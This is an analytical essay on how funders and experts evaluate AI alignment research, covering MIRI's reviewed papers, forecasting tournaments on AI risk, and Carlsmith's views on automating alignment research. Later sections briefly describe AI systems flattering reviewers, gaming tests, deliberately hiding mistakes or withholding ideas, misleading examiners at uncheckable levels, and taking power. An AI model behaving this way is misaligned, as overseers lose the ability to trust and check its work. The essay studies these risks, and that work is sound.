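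The two outside reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" both had a low opinion of it, but they gave different accounts of earlier research. One listed nine related works and said that earlier results already covered some cases of unbounded delay. The other didn't know of any other paper that had considered unbounded delays. The first also found gaps in the main proof, and wrote that a correct version would take a month or two to write up. If we counted only their verdicts, we would miss that at least one of them didn't know the earlier research well.

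Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. Soares rejected another of the first reviewer's points, that the paper should have tried a simpler standard method. He said that this method fails on an example in the paper, which MIRI had constructed to show this.

The reviewers also judged the papers separately, and Soares thought this hid their value. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very interesting by itself. The first gave a way to respect logical connections between statements, and the second gave a way to learn from patterns in the statements. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for doing these two things didn't work together, and trying to combine them led MIRI to a more general theory called logical induction.

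### Predicting a bad review

Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down his forecasts. He gave "Asymptotic Convergence" an 8% chance of a good outside review, 57% of a middling one and 35% of a bad one. He gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a good one. These forecasts did fairly well, but he gave the paper on self-checking proofs only a 10% chance of a good review, and its outside reviewer called the results an important milestone. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

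MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, a poor review is only weak evidence against the programme. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer is unimpressed 90% of the time when a research programme is making no progress and 75% of the time when it is making progress. A poor review then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against the programme, or about a quarter of a bit of evidence. A favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for the programme, or about 1.3 bits.

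Yudkowsky objected to one of the criteria. In an email that Soares quotes, he wrote that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have simple cores, and that reviewers who haven't struggled with the problem will think they could have found those techniques themselves. He considered a difficult proof a sign that researchers were still confused. This is a good reason not to mark a result down for being easy. But useless results can also be easy, so we still need another way to identify the useful ones.

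A research group that expects critics to be unimpressed whatever it does also has to say what would show that it was failing. Soares's answer was a track record, which he hoped would make MIRI's mathematical intuitions easier for outsiders to judge as it solved problems or failed to solve them.

### What changed in 2017

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a single researcher, whom Open Philanthropy described as outstanding in machine learning and interested in AI safety. It had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would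 look like an endorsement, since it had made several others in the field.

The value of one enthusiastic review depends on how many people a funder asks. Suppose a reviewer is enthusiastic 20% of the time about a valuable programme and 5% of the time about a worthless one. One enthusiastic review from the only person asked has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the programme. If ten people give independent opinions and exactly one is enthusiastic, the ratio is

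(10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) / (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) = 0.85

The same review is now part of a set of opinions that, together, count slightly against the programme. Open Philanthropy had reasons not to give its reviewers equal weight. It thought the new reviewer was unusually well qualified, and logical induction was a later result than the papers the outside reviewers had judged. Either reason could justify giving the new review more weight, but a funder could find similar reasons to favour almost any opinion it liked. It would be safer to decide before the reviews arrive whose opinion should count most.

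### Insiders and outsiders

Of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have been more optimistic because he understood the work better. But people also spend longer on subjects they already find promising, so we would expect some association between experience and optimism even if the research were worthless.

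Richard Ngo, who compares the study of agents to physics, takes the first view. In a 2026 debate about the history of AI safety, he argued that the leading researchers in agent foundations see most clearly how the subject might produce a theory as powerful as expected utility theory. Another participant, who contributed to one of the field's best-known results, called the subject "extremely fun" but doubted that it had much to do with the AI systems now under development. That opinion deserves extra weight because it goes against the speaker's own interest.

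Ngo also complained that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, no longer aims for progress through new concepts. Funding may be one cause. In 2016 Open Philanthropy saw it as a weakness that only one of MIRI's recent recruits had much practical experience of machine learning, because it expected safety research to work best alongside the newest systems. MIRI had already announced a second research programme closer to machine learning. If funders prefer theories that resemble current engineering, researchers will propose fewer theories that don't, and experts who know only current engineering will judge the ones they do propose.

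Dewey estimated in 2017 that a mature version of MIRI's main research programme had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people to build safe AI, allowing for the other approaches they could use. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of it, because few others would.

### Forecasters who could not agree

We can ask experts what would change their minds instead of asking them for a verdict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists and general forecasters disagreed widely. It followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration on AI, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The 22 participants disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The worried participants were specialists, while most of the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records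 on shorter-term questions.

The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 200, or nearly 8 bits. The participants discussed the question for weeks, but neither group moved much towards the other.

They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The institute's data files include the example of Eve, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the probability of a certain kind of deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15%. Her estimate for the catastrophe would stay at 3% if the attack happened, so the question of whether it will happen has no value for her.

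A question can be important to both sides of a disagreement without being likely to bring them together. If both sides assign the same probabilities to its possible answers, the expected difference between their estimates of the disputed claim stays the same, because the average of each side's possible later estimates must equal its present one. A good question is therefore one where the two sides expect different answers.

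| | Chance of the event | Present estimate of the risk | Estimate if the event happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 50% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 3% | 22% | 2% |

The two now differ by 17 percentage points. That gap will shrink to 3 points if the event happens and to 13 if it doesn't.

The participants found no question nearly as good as this. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the gap by about one percentage point out of 20, so both groups could watch the same events for years and still disagree almost as much. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after 2030, where the superforecasters' records are less relevant and the specialists have no record.

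They agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result. The dispute is therefore partly about how fast AI will become dangerous and how much time people will have to respond, rather than whether it ever could.

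The researchers later published the work in *Risk Analysis*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents it as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The Cogitate study of consciousness had an advantage because the theories it tested made different predictions about brains, which researchers could scan immediately.

### Can institutions recognise a solution?

Soares has since argued that institutions won't be able to tell real solutions from false ones without a mature science of AI. He imagines a regulator deciding which companies may build more capable systems. One company says its model rarely says anything offensive, another says its model can't yet deceive people, and a third says several AI systems will monitor each other. The right answer might be that nobody understands these systems well enough to proceed. But no applicant has a reason to say so,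 and a regulator who can't name the missing knowledge will find it hard to keep refusing permission.

Soares also describes what a mature science would look like. Several teams would show that they understood existing models, for example by hand-coding programs that do some of what the models learned to do, or by predicting strange failures before anyone observed them. They would have competing theories of how more capable systems would behave. Officials could then follow the scientists' consensus without understanding every detail, though he isn't confident that this would work either.

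These demonstrations would be evidence of how well researchers understand present models. Soares warns that even a theory that explains all the laboratory data might fail when an AI system first has a real opportunity to take power, because nobody could have observed it in that position. A regulator would still need a reason to trust the theory in that situation.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about some kinds of research. He divides work by how people can judge it:

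- In some tasks, a number shows whether the work succeeded, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- In what he calls normal science, researchers compare ideas with experiments, or check mathematics by established methods.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy and the study of the distant future, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research. Much alignment research is experimental, so he expects that experts can judge it fairly well. This partly answers Soares, but it helps least with the theories in dispute here. A theorem about agents belongs to normal science because mathematicians can check it, but the claim that it describes a future machine is mainly conceptual until somebody finds a way to test it.

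### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research make this difference more important. Carlsmith separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. When professors write a textbook on string theory, a reader can study its claims or rely on the professors' reputations and the review process. People usually do some of both. They may trust a colleague's argument partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right.

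Reviewers often have less reason to trust an AI system than to trust a colleague. A system might learn to tell reviewers what they want to hear, or find a way to pass a test without doing the work. A system with hostile aims might deliberately hide mistakes in its research or withhold its best ideas. Reviewers who could reliably catch a colleague's honest mistakes might miss this behaviour.

A computer can check a proof line by line, which removes one source of doubt, but it can't show that the theorem is relevant to safety. The 2015 paper on self-checking proofs was about this kind of software. It was motivated by the case of a program that can rewrite its own code and has to confirm that each new version is acceptable. The mathematician Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of logic of this general kind can't prove its own consistency. MIRI's researchers partly avoided this limit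 by having each version trust a slightly weaker one, and they wrote software that proves the necessary theorems.

The two advisers who reviewed the paper found no mistakes in the proofs, and one called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both still doubted that the result would matter, because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. Soares replied that rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate a method that doesn't work. Checking the proofs again wouldn't settle this disagreement.

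Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 theorems, all with valid proofs, and ten of them are useful for safety. A reviewer approves 80% of the useful ones and 5% of the rest, so about 14% of the approved theorems are useful. If the system learns which kinds of introduction and example impress the reviewer, the reviewer might approve 40% of the theorems that aren't useful. Only 2% of the approved theorems would then be useful.

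Carlsmith suggests several ways to help reviewers, such as having AI systems divide a large question into smaller ones or argue opposite sides in front of a judge. He doubts that such methods would let a crowd of untrained people judge new work in string theory. But he focuses on AI research at the level of the best human experts, which other experts should find easier to judge than research by a far more intelligent machine.

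Experimenters can also test whether a system's good work extends to harder problems. They could train it on the easiest problems and check its answers to problems one level harder. Good answers would be some evidence that it will also do well at a third level, where nobody can check its answers directly. But a system that is deliberately misleading its examiners could answer well at the second level and cheat at the third, so the experimenters need separate evidence that it isn't misleading them.

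Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental research first, then use it to improve these methods before relying on AI for conceptual research. This order makes sense, but it could direct most of the effort to questions that are easy to test. He notes that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so training a system to meet an expert's standard requires choosing an expert.

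### Screening hard or testing cheaply

A funder with a limited budget could pay for full studies of a few theories chosen by experts, or for cheap first tests of many theories. Suppose there are 100 theories, two of which are right, and the funder has 100 units of money. A full study costs 10 units and shows whether a theory is right. A cheap test costs half a unit.

Under the first policy, experts choose ten theories for full study. Under the second, the funder runs a cheap test on all 100 theories, for 50 units in total, and spends the rest on full studies of five that pass, chosen at random if more than five do. The table shows how many of the two right theories each policy finds on average, ignoring the cost of the experts' time.

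| Policy | Assumption | Right theories found |
|---|---|---|
| Experts choose ten | They do no better than chance | 0.20 |
| Experts choose ten | They include each right theory 30% of the time | 0.60 |
| Experts choose ten | They include each right theory 60% of the time | 1.20 |
| Cheap tests first | 80% of right theories and 5% of wrong ones pass | 1.23 |
| Cheap tests first | 80% of right theories and 20% of wrong ones pass | 0.39 |
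| Cheap tests first | 80% of right theories and 50% of wrong ones pass | 0.16 |
| Cheap tests first | 20% of right theories and 5% of wrong ones pass | 0.33 |

With a good cheap test, experts have to recognise right theories more than 60% of the time to do as well. But if half the wrong theories pass, the funder would do better to skip the tests and choose ten theories at random. Wrong theories of intelligence could easily pass this often if they were designed to fit present systems. The last row shows what could happen to theories that apply only to much more capable machines. Even right ones might do badly in a test on a chatbot, and the funder would then discard most of them.

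The reviewers of MIRI's papers suggested suitable first tests. One wanted natural examples in which the algorithm from "Inductive Coherence" gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't. The reviewer of the paper on self-checking proofs wanted the method tried on a particular piece of software. That would take more work, and Soares reported that work on this had run into practical difficulties. Such tests could show that a theory does nothing new even in a simple case, though they wouldn't show that it describes future AI.

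The funder could also combine the policies. Suppose experts reject only the 50 theories they like least, and keep each right theory 90% of the time. Cheap tests of the other 50 cost 25 units, leaving enough for seven full studies. If the tests pass 80% of right theories and 5% of wrong ones, the funder finds about 1.4 of the two right theories, more than under either policy alone. Judging whether a theory belongs in the better half is much easier than picking the best ten, and a panel could do it without spending 100 hours on every research programme.
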